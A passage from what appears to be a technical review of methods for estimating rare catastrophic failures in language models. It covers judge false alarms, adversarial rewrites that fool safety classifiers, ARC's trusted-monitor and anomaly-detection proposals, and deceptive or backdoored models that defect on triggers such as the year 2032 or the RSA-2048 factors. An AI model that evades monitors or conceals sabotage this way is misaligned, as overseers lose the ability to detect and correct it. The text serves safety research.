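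The reported figures put some limit on how often the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers. Suppose it did so at the same rate on every query. For Olmo, 17.9% of queries had a flag, so the rate cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000 answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74% of queries had a flag, and a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 would produce that result even if none of the answers were harmful.

If every flag were a false alarm, the judge would have wrongly flagged Llama's harmless answers about seven times as often as Olmo's. Fiedler's results make such a gap between models conceivable. But in one published example, Llama-3.1-8B offers "general information" on fake passports and then starts to list the steps for making one. So some of the flags are real, though we can't tell how many without human labels.

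This uncertainty matters less for the main result of Angell and colleagues, a method for estimating these probabilities from far fewer samples. They compared the method's estimates with counts from the same judge, and the close agreement shows that it recovers the rate at which the judge flags answers. But some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, and treating such a number as the probability of a harmful answer assumes that the judge's false alarms on that query are even rarer.

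*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for the same judge under different conditions. It tested four open models on 100 harmful queries, using direct requests and several kinds of jailbreak, and people then labelled 6,642 of the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. (The percentages beside these counts are the wrong way round, but the paper also notes that labels became scarcer as the degree of harm rose, which fits the counts.)

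If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false alarms, even though the labellers counted partial help and even instructions that would not work as harmful. The figure may not apply to the tests by Angell and colleagues, who used plain requests, whereas some of the jailbreaks garble the query and can distort the answer too.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* then ran four other judges on a balanced selection of 2,746 labelled answers and found them only slightly more accurate than a coin flip on average. This understates their accuracy on unfiltered answers, because the selection contains only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged and so leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. The study also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it did not flag.

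One of the jailbreaks, Best-of-N, produces up to 10,000 answers to slightly altered versions of a query and keeps the one that a judge rates as most harmful. This favours answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, and the study finds that such false alarms inflate Best-of-N's reported success disproportionately. It recommends that testers multiply the flagged rate by the share of flags that people confirm, collect several flagged answers per query instead of one, or use only queries whose answers judges assess more consistently.

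These remedies work better for jailbreak research, where harm is fairly common, than for finding very rare failures. Developers cannot count on a catastrophe being easy to judge, and requiring several flags can hide a rare failure. With 10,000 samples and a false positive rate of 10^-4, a safe query collects one false flag on average. Requiring five flags instead of one would reduce the chance of wrongly counting it as harmful from 63% to about 0.4%. But a query that really does produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the kind testers are looking for, would usually fall short of five flags too.

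### Noise, blind spots and errors that training exploits

Some of a judge's errors are random. A language model that samples its reasoning may flag an answer on one run and pass it on the next, so repeating the judgment helps. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer on one run in 1,000, and the runs are independent, it will do so three times in a row only once in a billion. Requiring three flags would lower a TPR of 0.9 to 0.73, which is a small loss in comparison.

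Repeating the judgement does not correct a blind spot, which is a kind of answer the judge consistently gets wrong in the same way. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) looked for blind spots in four open judges. They took 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in a different style without changing its meaning. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels agreed with those labels on at least 99% of the rewritten answers.

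| Judge | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmful answers missed when told as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 answers of each kind, one answer changes a rate by two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers because they read like a story. Turning the answers into bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. A developer who measured the TPR on one style would therefore have the wrong figure for another, and nobody knows what style a catastrophic answer would be written in.

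The judges in the table are also far less accurate than rare events require. Their lowest FPR is 10%, a million times the 10^-7 in the earlier example. This comparison is harsh, because the judges date from 2024 and the test answers were harder than ordinary traffic. But Anthropic's newer classifiers still refuse 0.05% of ordinary requests, which is 5,000 times the 10^-7 rate.

Eiras and colleagues also altered the answers to mislead the judges, while leaving the harmful content intact. One such change made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, classify every harmful answer as safe. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers does not apply to answers chosen because they fool it.

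Training can select for catastrophes that the judge misses, even if no one intends it. Suppose that a model produces a catastrophe once in 10,000 outputs. 99% of these catastrophes are crude, and the judge always flags them. The other 1% are subtle, and the judge never flags them, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.99. If the developer trains the model until the flags stop, only the subtle catastrophes remain, at a rate of one in a million outputs. The TPR is now zero, but a developer who still uses 0.99 will estimate that the probability of catastrophe, p, is zero because the judge flags nothing.

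In this example, training penalised only the catastrophic outputs that the judge could recognise. The subtle ones remained without any planning by the model. If they also receive a higher reward, for instance because a program with a hidden flaw runs faster, training will make them more common.

### A weaker model as the detector

The Alignment Research Center wants a detector that can handle a model more capable than itself, possibly one trying to deceive it. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine each action. To make up for the difference in ability, the trusted model could break the action into pieces and study each one at length. It could ask the stronger model what each piece is for and look for contradictions in the answers. It could also run experiments to test those answers and look for side effects, and flag anything it did not understand.

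In the chemical plant from the previous section, the trusted model might ask why the control program keeps the last pressure reading. The assistant might answer that this smooths out brief gaps in the signal. The trusted model could then test the program with a simulated sensor restart at noon, when it works correctly, and find no flaw. It would catch the flaw only if it tried a restart between midnight and 1 a.m.

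If the trusted model chooses its experiments at random, it may have a small chance of trying the right one. Suppose that the detector flags every possible catastrophic output with a probability of at least r. The flagged rate is then at least r × p, which means that

p ≤ flagged rate / r.

If r is one in a million and the developer can show that the flagged rate is below 10^-15, then p is below 10^-9. This bound still holds if training changes which catastrophes the model produces, because r is a minimum over all of them rather than an average. Training that lowers the flagged rate therefore also lowers the bound on p.

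If the detector has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe, as in the example of crude and subtle catastrophes, r is zero and there is no bound, however high the average TPR. A deceptive model could exploit this gap.

A detector that catches one catastrophe in a million would be useless for counting catastrophes, since about a million would have to occur before it flagged one. It becomes useful only with a method for estimating the rate of flags before any flag appears.

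A low chance of detection also makes false alarms more serious, because the flagged rate differs noticeably between a dangerous model and a safe one only if the FPR is well below p × TPR. The deceptive model in the earlier example had a p of 10^-10, so if the detector catches one catastrophe in a million, the FPR must be well below 10^-16.

Flagging everything the trusted model does not understand makes this requirement harder to meet. The strategy can succeed only if the stronger model learns to almost always propose actions that the trusted model can follow.

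### Can the detector withstand training?

In an online discussion of the Center's proposal, a reader pointed out that developers could simply train the model against a monitor. The reader argued that if this failed because the model learned to exploit the monitor's mistakes, training against an estimated probability of catastrophe should fail in the same way, since the estimate depends on a detector that also makes mistakes. One of the Center's researchers agreed that the detector has to be reasonably robust, but thought it would be enough for it to have at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe.

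The bound on p supports him if false alarms are rare enough. One in a million is also far less than anyone would ask of a monitor, which has to catch a catastrophe the first time. But no one has shown that a detector meets even this standard against a more capable model, and it is hard to see how a test could. Testers can measure how often a detector catches the catastrophes they have thought of, but r depends on whichever catastrophe the detector is least likely to catch.

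The reader also thought that making the detector better would make the flagged rate harder to estimate. If the detector were a small network that classified each action in a single pass, developers would probably have enough compute to run it on every action after release, and would need an estimate much less. The Center's detector would instead reason at length, question another model and run experiments. An estimator would have to predict the result of all this, including thousands of words that the trusted model samples one after another.

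The researcher expects detectors to be neural networks that use tools such as Python and the scientific literature. He thinks estimating rare events in a single pass is already so hard that any method that worked in the worst case would probably extend to longer reasoning. The reader doubted this because each sampled word is an abrupt choice between alternatives, which is hard to analyze mathematically. Neither had experimental evidence.

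### Looking for the reason behind a harmless appearance

The Center hopes to strengthen an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which means searching inside a model for an unusual reason behind a normal-looking result. Developers would start with a large set of actions they are confident are harmless and look for an explanation, based on the model's internal computations, of why the detector passes them. They would then check whether the same explanation holds for each new action the detector passes.

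If the model chose an action because it would fool the trusted model, the usual explanation should no longer fit, and the developers could treat the action as suspect without understanding what was wrong with it. If the method worked, r could be above zero even for catastrophes that the trusted model cannot recognise from the action alone.

No one has a working algorithm for this. One difficulty, described in the previous section, is that an honest system may also succeed for unusual reasons. A former researcher at the Center sees another difficulty with deceptive models. Such a model may behave well in training because that serves its long-term aims, and later do harm because harm then serves the same aims. In that sense it acts for its usual reason throughout, so there is no anomaly to find. A narrower definition of the usual reason might catch the change, but would also raise more false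 alarms about harmless novelties.

The trusted actions may also include small acts of sabotage that the developers missed. The explanation of the model's normal behaviour would then include the reasons for that sabotage, and a larger act of the same kind might not stand out.

The Center often works on a simpler version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and a fast, untrusted one has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any disagreement between them, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. But if the slow model searches the web or consults people, its answers depend partly on what it finds. An explanation of why the fast model usually agrees would then have to include facts about the outside world, which nobody can learn by examining the workings of either model.

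## Choosing the inputs over which the probability is taken

A model's probability of failure can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the inputs it receives. The model in the earlier example always fails on queries that contain a certain odd string and never fails on the rest. A failure rate such as one in a billion is therefore meaningful only for a stated input distribution D.

The ideal input distribution D would be the stream of queries that the model will receive after release, but nobody has that stream in advance. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that the distribution people care about looks like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", and that the Center had spent very little time on the problem. He thinks developers can safely learn D from samples, although the Center refuses to judge a model from samples. Developers have to count how often people ask for homework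 help rather than relationship advice, because they cannot deduce it. Training may also have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the queries to do so unless someone has planted misleading data among them.

Samples reveal little about rare queries, however. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose that each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the three are independent, the chance of a prompt with all of them is (2/10,000)^3, or 8 × 10^-12. But if one in ten of the extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the chance is 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times as high. Even then, 10,000 samples would probably contain no such prompt. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so examining the model may not reveal it.

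### How far an estimate carries over

An estimate made on one distribution can still limit the risk on another. Write D(x) for the probability of input x under D, and Q(x) for its probability in deployment. Suppose that no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under D, so that Q(x) ≤ K × D(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the inputs on which the model fails gives

P(failure in deployment) = Σ Q(x) ≤ K × Σ D(x) = K × P(failure under D).

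If K is 10^6 and the probability under D is 10^-10, the probability in deployment is at most 10^-4. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to 100,000 failures a day. To get the limit below one a day, the probability under D would have to be less than 10^-15.

The failure probability can rise by as much as the bound allows. If a thousand of a day's billion queries contain the odd string, the string is 10^9 times as likely as it was in the tests, and the failure probability rises by the same factor, from 10^-15 to 10^-6.

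Only the inputs on which the model fails affect the result. A developer could badly misjudge how many people want recipes without affecting the bound, as long as the model handles every recipe request safely. But a developer who doesn't know which inputs cause failures has to find a K that holds for all inputs.

If D gives zero probability to some deployment input, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't limit the probability of failure in deployment, even if the probability of failure under D is exactly zero. Sampling from a fixed list of a million test prompts has this problem, because any prompt not on the list has zero probability. Wu and Hilton therefore want D to be "wide enough" to cover any input the model might receive in deployment.

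### Building a wide distribution

The probabilities in D must add up to 1, so the more inputs D covers, the lower the probability of each one is on average. The Alignment Research Center has a few rough ideas for balancing broad coverage against the probability of each input.

One way to choose the input distribution is to add noise to the training data. Suppose a developer takes a 100-token training message and gives each token a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a particular message that differs from the original in three places would come up about 3 times in 10^21 tries. Most of the noisy messages would still be readable, since only one token changes on average. But they would look like training messages with typos, whereas a new kind of request usually differs from an old one in many places at once.

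With enough noise, D becomes the uniform distribution, in which every string of a given length is equally likely. It includes any catastrophic inputs of that length, but gives each one a tiny probability. A particular message of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^-468, so if one deployment query in a billion is that message, K is at least 10^459. Nearly all strings are also gibberish. The Center accepts that the failures found this way may be highly unrealistic, but thinks that making them rarer might still make a model safer in practice.

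Wu and Hilton use eight input distributions in their experiments. Each draws every token independently, so the resulting text isn't realistic. Hilton describes these distributions as a simple first thing to try.

A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its failures, can supply more realistic inputs. The team might use a language model to rewrite training inputs or to invent new situations. Such a procedure turns random numbers into inputs, so it defines a distribution. The developer can then ask how likely an attempt is to succeed, even if every attempt so far has failed. If each attempt has a 10^-12 chance of success, a team that made a million attempts a day would probably find nothing in a thousand years, but an estimator that worked for probabilities this small could still detect the danger.

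A generating model puts most of its probability on plausible text. Without sampling restrictions, it also gives every string some probability, so K in the bound is finite. K can still be huge, because small errors multiply over a long input. If each token of a 1,000-token input is 10% more likely in deployment than under the generator, the whole input is about 10^41 times as likely.

The developer doesn't have to choose one of these distributions. If the developer draws from ten of them with equal chances, every input is at least a tenth as likely as under any one of the ten. Adding a distribution therefore has little downside, but somebody has to think of it first. At Hilton's talk, a listener doubted that testers could do this and gave ice cream as an example of a human taste that nobody would have predicted.

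Matolcsi has a similar doubt. He thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on it when nobody can point to a single example. He also notes that D need not resemble deployment if developers only want a number to reduce in training. It would then help if D greatly exaggerated the danger, but the estimate would no longer forecast the risk in deployment.

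### Telling a deceptive model from a benign one

A wide D also matters for the Alignment Research Center's argument that a sensitive enough estimator could tell a deceptive model from a benign one. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A deceptive model will take a catastrophic action if it believes that it has a real opportunity to do so.
2. Its judgement is imperfect, so a wide enough D contains some test inputs that it mistakes for real opportunities.
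3. A benign model doesn't look for such opportunities, and catastrophic actions are too complex for it to take by accident.
4. The detector C has some chance of recognising whatever the deceptive model does.

This argument is appealing because the deceptive model has to take some risk to be dangerous. If it acts only on stronger evidence, it is harder to fool but also misses more real opportunities.

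It is unclear how often models make such mistakes. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) asserts that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, but gives no measurements. Even a model that recognises nearly every test might be wrong about one in ten billion, which is enough for the argument to hold.

The Center points out that a deceptive model could also choose at random when to act, without judging its situation, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to act eventually. If it acted on one input in ten billion, it would have a 90% chance of passing a billion tests. At a billion queries a day, it would then act about 36 times in its first year of deployment. This should be the easiest kind of deception for an estimator to detect, because the failure is equally likely in tests and in deployment, and K is 1.

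### A model that waits for 2032

Newspaper articles with altered dates would probably not trigger a failure in Hilton's model, which is built to fail only in 2032. Adding noise to the articles wouldn't help much either, because if an article gives the year in ten places, the chance that random swaps change all ten to 2032 is about 10^-67.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers don't know how to fill in, such as the name of the president. If testers randomise enough of these details, some article in the distribution may look convincing. They only need a combination that the model treats as real. It doesn't have to match the real 2032, because the model has no information about who will be president then either.

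Suppose that an article must get ten details right to trigger a failure, and that a random choice for each detail has a one in 100 chance of passing the model's check. The model then fails on 10^-20 of the inputs drawn from D. But when 2032 arrives, nearly every input will pass all ten checks, so the model would almost certainly fail in deployment.

In the Center's terms this is a success, because the trigger has nonzero probability under D. But if a benign model sets off the detector by accident at a similar rate, testers can't use the estimate to tell the two models apart. If they could get five of the details right themselves, they would raise the deceptive model's probability to 10^-10, which would be much easier to distinguish from the benign model's. They would also have to suspect that the date mattered, or at least use a procedure that varied it.

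### A trigger that testers cannot construct

A deceptive model could wait for a signal that it can verify with certainty. In an old example of Christiano's, which Matolcsi retells, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with today's computers. When somebody eventually does and the model sees the factors, it will stop behaving well.

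The model in this example doesn't need to judge whether it is being tested, so the premise that it sometimes makes mistakes no longer helps. Testers cannot fake the signal, because if they put random primes of the right length into their test inputs, the chance of hitting one of the two factors is about one in 10^305. Even a perfect estimator would give a probability of about that size, and Matolcsi expects that training against such a small probability would leave the model's plan unchanged.

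The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a similar limit for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. If the attacker may choose this input, called the trigger, a defender can in general do no better than chance. The attacker can take two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, so nothing marks either function as the honest one. The Center's formal work avoids this by choosing the trigger at random before the attacker builds the backdoored function, but a deceptive model could choose its own.

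Hilton suggests that testers could partly avoid the difficulty by defining D by a property of the inputs, without being able to produce any. His example uses a hash function, a calculation that is quick to run but very hard to reverse. Testers could take D to be all the inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even if they couldn't find one. For RSA-2048, they could take D to be news reports that contain the correct factors. The model would fail on nearly all of these inputs, so the probability would be close to 1 instead of 10^-305.

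Such a D would be useless for sampling, and an estimator would have to work directly from the description. The testers would also need to know which puzzle the model had chosen.

### Benign models that set off the detector

The premise that benign models almost never set off C also depends on D. Suppose C flags any text containing a workable plan to release a pathogen. A benign assistant that repeats text on request will set off C whenever a user asks it to repeat such a plan. This practically never happens under the uniform distribution, because a random string is very unlikely to contain a plan, but it might happen once in a million inputs under a red team's generator that writes about pathogens. A deceptive model that misbehaved once in ten billion inputs would then be impossible to detect this way.

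More realistic inputs can therefore raise the failure probability of both models. The developer could let C see the request as well as the answer, and count only harm that the model added itself.

This stricter definition would not exclude every innocent failure. A benign model might still invent a harmful plan if a jailbreak confused it. The developer would want to fix this too, but a high estimate of the failure probability would not show that the model was deceptive.

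### Using what the model knows

The Alignment Research Center hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that it can catch deceptive models that a wider D would miss. A model that waits to see the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving presumably expects someone to publish them. If it assigns this a 30% chance within ten years, the estimate should include a 30% chance that inputs containing the factors arrive in that time, although nobody can write one yet. The same would apply if the model had predicted another event from what the Center calls "arcane sociological principles".

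This standard would not give an accurate forecast of every failure. In Matolcsi's example of the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, the model may contain no information about how often the three properties occur together. The Center accepts this because it only needs to know about a correlation if the model contains information about it. Matolcsi finds that reasonable for deliberate harm but of little use for random misbehaviour, since a model usually contains no information about how often such misbehaviour will be triggered.

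He also says that after a year at the Center he still doesn't understand what it means for a model to know something in this sense. If it means the probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, developers again face the earlier problem of extracting a hidden belief, and he doesn't see how a method for estimating probabilities over many inputs would help. His colleagues sometimes spoke instead of what the training process knows, an idea he still cannot explain.

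The researcher at the Center who wrote in 2026 gives a more definite version, in which developers would build the estimator alongside the model and add each fact to it as the model learned that fact in training. If a harmful plan then relied on a scientific discovery that no human had made, the estimator would have the discovery too. He thinks developers would have to watch the training because it would be infeasible to recover all these facts from the finished model. But he admits that the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify what a model has learned and pass it to an estimator.

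## Sampling where the failure is common

Nearly all naive samples are cases in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling instead draws from a proposal distribution, in which the failure is common, and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. The method works the same way for rare inputs and for rare outputs to a single query, so x can stand for either.

Write p(x) for the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The probability of failure is

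P = Σ p(x) × F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x).

The last expression is an average over draws from the proposal. Testers can therefore draw n samples from q, add up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the samples that fail, and divide by n. If the proposal makes a failure 100 times as common, each occurrence has a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can.

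Suppose a failure has probability 10^-6 under the original distribution and 0.1 under the proposal, and every failing x has the same weight, 10^-5. A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000 = 10^-6. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is about 9.5%. Naive sampling would need about 110 million samples to be as precise.

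This example is unusually favourable because its weights are equal. If the proposal makes some failures a million times as common and others only ten times as common, a few heavily weighted samples will dominate the total, and the estimate will vary widely from one run to the next. The best proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Every weight would then equal P, so a single sample would give the exact answer, but testers would already have to know P to calculate that weight.

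### A precise estimate that is too low

Sampling from a proposal may miss some kinds of failure. Suppose the model in the example also fails in a second way, with a probability of 9 in a million, so the true total is 10 in a million. The proposal produces this second kind of failure only once in a billion samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will still be one in a million, with an apparent error of 9.5%, when it is actually ten times too low.

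The method is still correct on average. About one run in a million would include a failure of the second kind, with a weight of 9,000, and would give an estimate of about 9 for the probability of failure. Averaging that impossible value with the results of all the other runs gives the right answer, but nobody carries out a million runs, and nothing in an ordinary run shows that the second kind of failure is missing.

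Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, deliberately produced a milder version of this error. They used a small model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores how toxic each story is. Two importance-sampling methods, aimed at stories that scored at least 5, gave estimates within 8% of the one from naive sampling. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 3, which made the failure more than six times as common, and reused the samples. Both estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

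Testers can guard against the worst errors by drawing one sample in ten from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which rules out absurd estimates such as 9. But this would not reveal the second kind of failure in the example, because only 100 of 1,000 samples would come from the original distribution, which produces that failure only 9 times in a million.

### Searching for rare inputs

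Wu and Hilton count a failure whenever the model's next token is one particular target token. They devised two proposal distributions, which both sample more heavily from inputs where the model gives the target a high score, called its logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It first draws a batch of 256 inputs from the original distribution. For each input it calculates the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much the logit would change if a different token stood in a given position. The average over the batch gives every token v a score s_i(v) in every position i. The next batch comes from

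q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) × exp(s_i(v) / T),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores count. At T = 1, a token that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it as before.

ITGIS repeats this for 256 batches and blends each new set of scores with the earlier ones, giving older batches less influence. Each batch also yields an importance-sampling estimate, with weights based on the distribution the batch came from. The final estimate is the average of these estimates.

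ITGIS fails when the output depends on combinations of tokens. For example, a model might output the target only if the last two tokens of the input are identical. ITGIS chooses each token independently, so it can make matches common only by favouring one token in both positions. It would then miss most of the other matching pairs, and its estimate would usually be too low.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the input as a whole. Its proposal is

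q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x) / T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, since the rescaling would require a sum over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk that, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to q:

1. Draw a starting input from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and calculate the gradient there.
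3. Draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common in that position and that should raise the target's logit.
4. Decide at random whether to accept the replacement. The chance depends on how likely the new input is under q compared with the old one, and on how easily the walk could step back again.
5. Repeat from step 2. Discard the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and keep the rest as samples.

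Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks side by side. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048, which gave 65,536 samples. The unknown rescaling factor cancels out if testers estimate it from the same samples, so the final estimate is

(sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the failures) / (sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over all samples).

The third step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as testers can calculate the weights. ITGIS did better on their smallest model and MHIS on their largest.

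Both methods need a suitable temperature. Wu and Hilton tried nine values on 100 target tokens with known probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, then used the best value for rarer tokens. A developer who fears a catastrophe may not have a more common failure of the same kind to tune the temperature on.

### Rare answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the other source of rarity, the randomness of a model's answers. They first showed how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per query. For each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, they compared one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, with 10,000 answers drawn at random.

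| Model | Queries with a flagged greedy answer | Queries with at least one flagged answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these flags are probably false alarms, as an earlier section explained. Still, the number of answers sampled per query affects even the ranking of the models. When Angell and colleagues drew few answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave flagged answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 answers per query, it gave flagged answers to more queries than Qwen2.5-7B.

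They sample answers from a less safe variant of the model under test. To make the variant, they find a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers, that is associated with refusing, and they weaken it. The variant complies with harmful queries more often but otherwise writes much like the original. They weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the variant's.

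Small differences between the two models compound over a long answer. If each token is 5% more likely under the variant than under the original, a 200-token answer is about 17,000 times as likely. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the variant's token probabilities with the original's and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. In the same example, switching after ten tokens without any blending would reduce the factor from 17,000 to about 1.6.

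They then have to choose how far to weaken the refusals, how much to blend and when to switch. Weakening refusals further produces more harmful answers, but many of them are answers that the original would almost never give, so they add little to the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore draw pilot answers from variants with many different settings. They choose the setting that gives the highest average of

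w(x) × h(x) × log q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge flags answer x and 0 otherwise, q(x) is the answer's probability under the setting being scored, and w(x) corrects for how the pilot answers were drawn. This favours settings that often produce the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give. It can't take account of a kind of harmful answer that never appears among the pilot answers.

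For each model, they chose one setting using a tenth of the queries and applied it to all the queries. In a test with 500 samples per query, the chosen setting gave a smaller error for all five models than the alternatives with other steering strengths.

### How far the saving has been checked

Angell and colleagues' estimates, which used 500 to 1,000 samples per query, mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. They therefore claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a figure that leaves out the pilot answers. The reduction could be far larger for rarer failures, as in the first example, but confirming that by counting would take far more than 10,000 answers.

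The reference counts are also unreliable near their lower limit. A harmful answer with a probability of 10^-5 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, and if it does appear, its estimated probability is at least 10^-4. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with a count of zero from the comparison, so among the rarest failures, only those whose counts happened to be too high remain. The comparison therefore provides good evidence for probabilities well above 10^-4, but little for an estimate such as 5 × 10^-12.

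They also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts, two failures that don't depend on harmful requests. For each, they used 20 leading questions and two models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and its tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but the combined weights can vary more in longer conversations.

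The variant must also fail in the same ways as the original, only more often, and this requirement is harder to meet. Weakening refusals makes sense for harmful requests, but it would not obviously help with the earlier chemical plant example, where the assistant hides a flaw that nobody requested. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* builds its less safe variant by adjusting the model's weights to make the chosen failure more common. This method could apply to more kinds of failure, but the developer still needs a detector that recognises the hidden flaw.

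### Rewording a query

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could check how much the wording of a query matters. They asked the language model Grok-3 to reword each query 25 times without trying to defeat the tested model's safety training. Grok-3 refused for four queries, which left 309. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was 9.3 × 10^-7 for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst new version, about 200,000 times as high.

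Part of such an increase comes from choosing the worst of 25 versions. The low estimate for the original wording is also uncertain, since the proposal may have missed some harmful answers. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst versions are more dangerous, at least according to the judge. On a subset of 100 queries, the share with at least one flagged answer in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

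A developer therefore needs estimates for many queries to learn about the risk after release. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

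This was a fairly easy test. If they split the reworded versions at random, as their description suggests, nearly every original query had versions in both groups, whereas users will ask about entirely new subjects. The formula also can't predict a query worse than any in the first group, because if no query there exceeded τ, the estimated F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any n.

### Approaching the failure in stages

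Splitting avoids the need for a proposal that reaches the failure in one step. It requires a score s that rises as an output gets closer to failing. Testers set a series of thresholds L1, L2 and so on up to LK, where reaching LK counts as a failure. The probability of failure is then a product:

P(s ≥ LK) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ LK | s ≥ LK−1).

The vertical bar means "given that". If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, their product is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, or 6,000 in total, splitting estimates this probability with a relative error of about 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same precision.

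Testers often set the thresholds as they go, for instance so that the top tenth of the samples passes each stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies one version of this method to a model's activations. The algorithm discards the samples below the threshold and copies the rest. It then varies the copies with a random walk that keeps their scores at or above the threshold. If the copies stay too similar, the samples are less independent, and the error can be larger than 23%.

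When an output develops over time, testers can instead copy it partway through and let each copy continue differently. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) sets two conditions: the simulation must be able to pause and resume from the same state, and each continuation must use fresh random numbers. Language models meet both, because testers can stop an answer after any token and have the model finish it several times.

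*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to models whose internal workings testers cannot see. Besides an estimate, its method produces example prompts and responses at each level of severity, so a developer can see what the model does as it gets closer to the failure.

A suitable score is hard to find. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 provides no intermediate stages, so splitting with it is no better than naive sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) calls the design of the stages the bottleneck of the classical method and says that jailbreaks have no natural score of this kind. It instead learns from data which cases are close to the failure. In the chemical plant example, a developer would have to define what counts as halfway to a hidden flaw, but a program with half of the flaw may work perfectly.

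### Rare stories from small models

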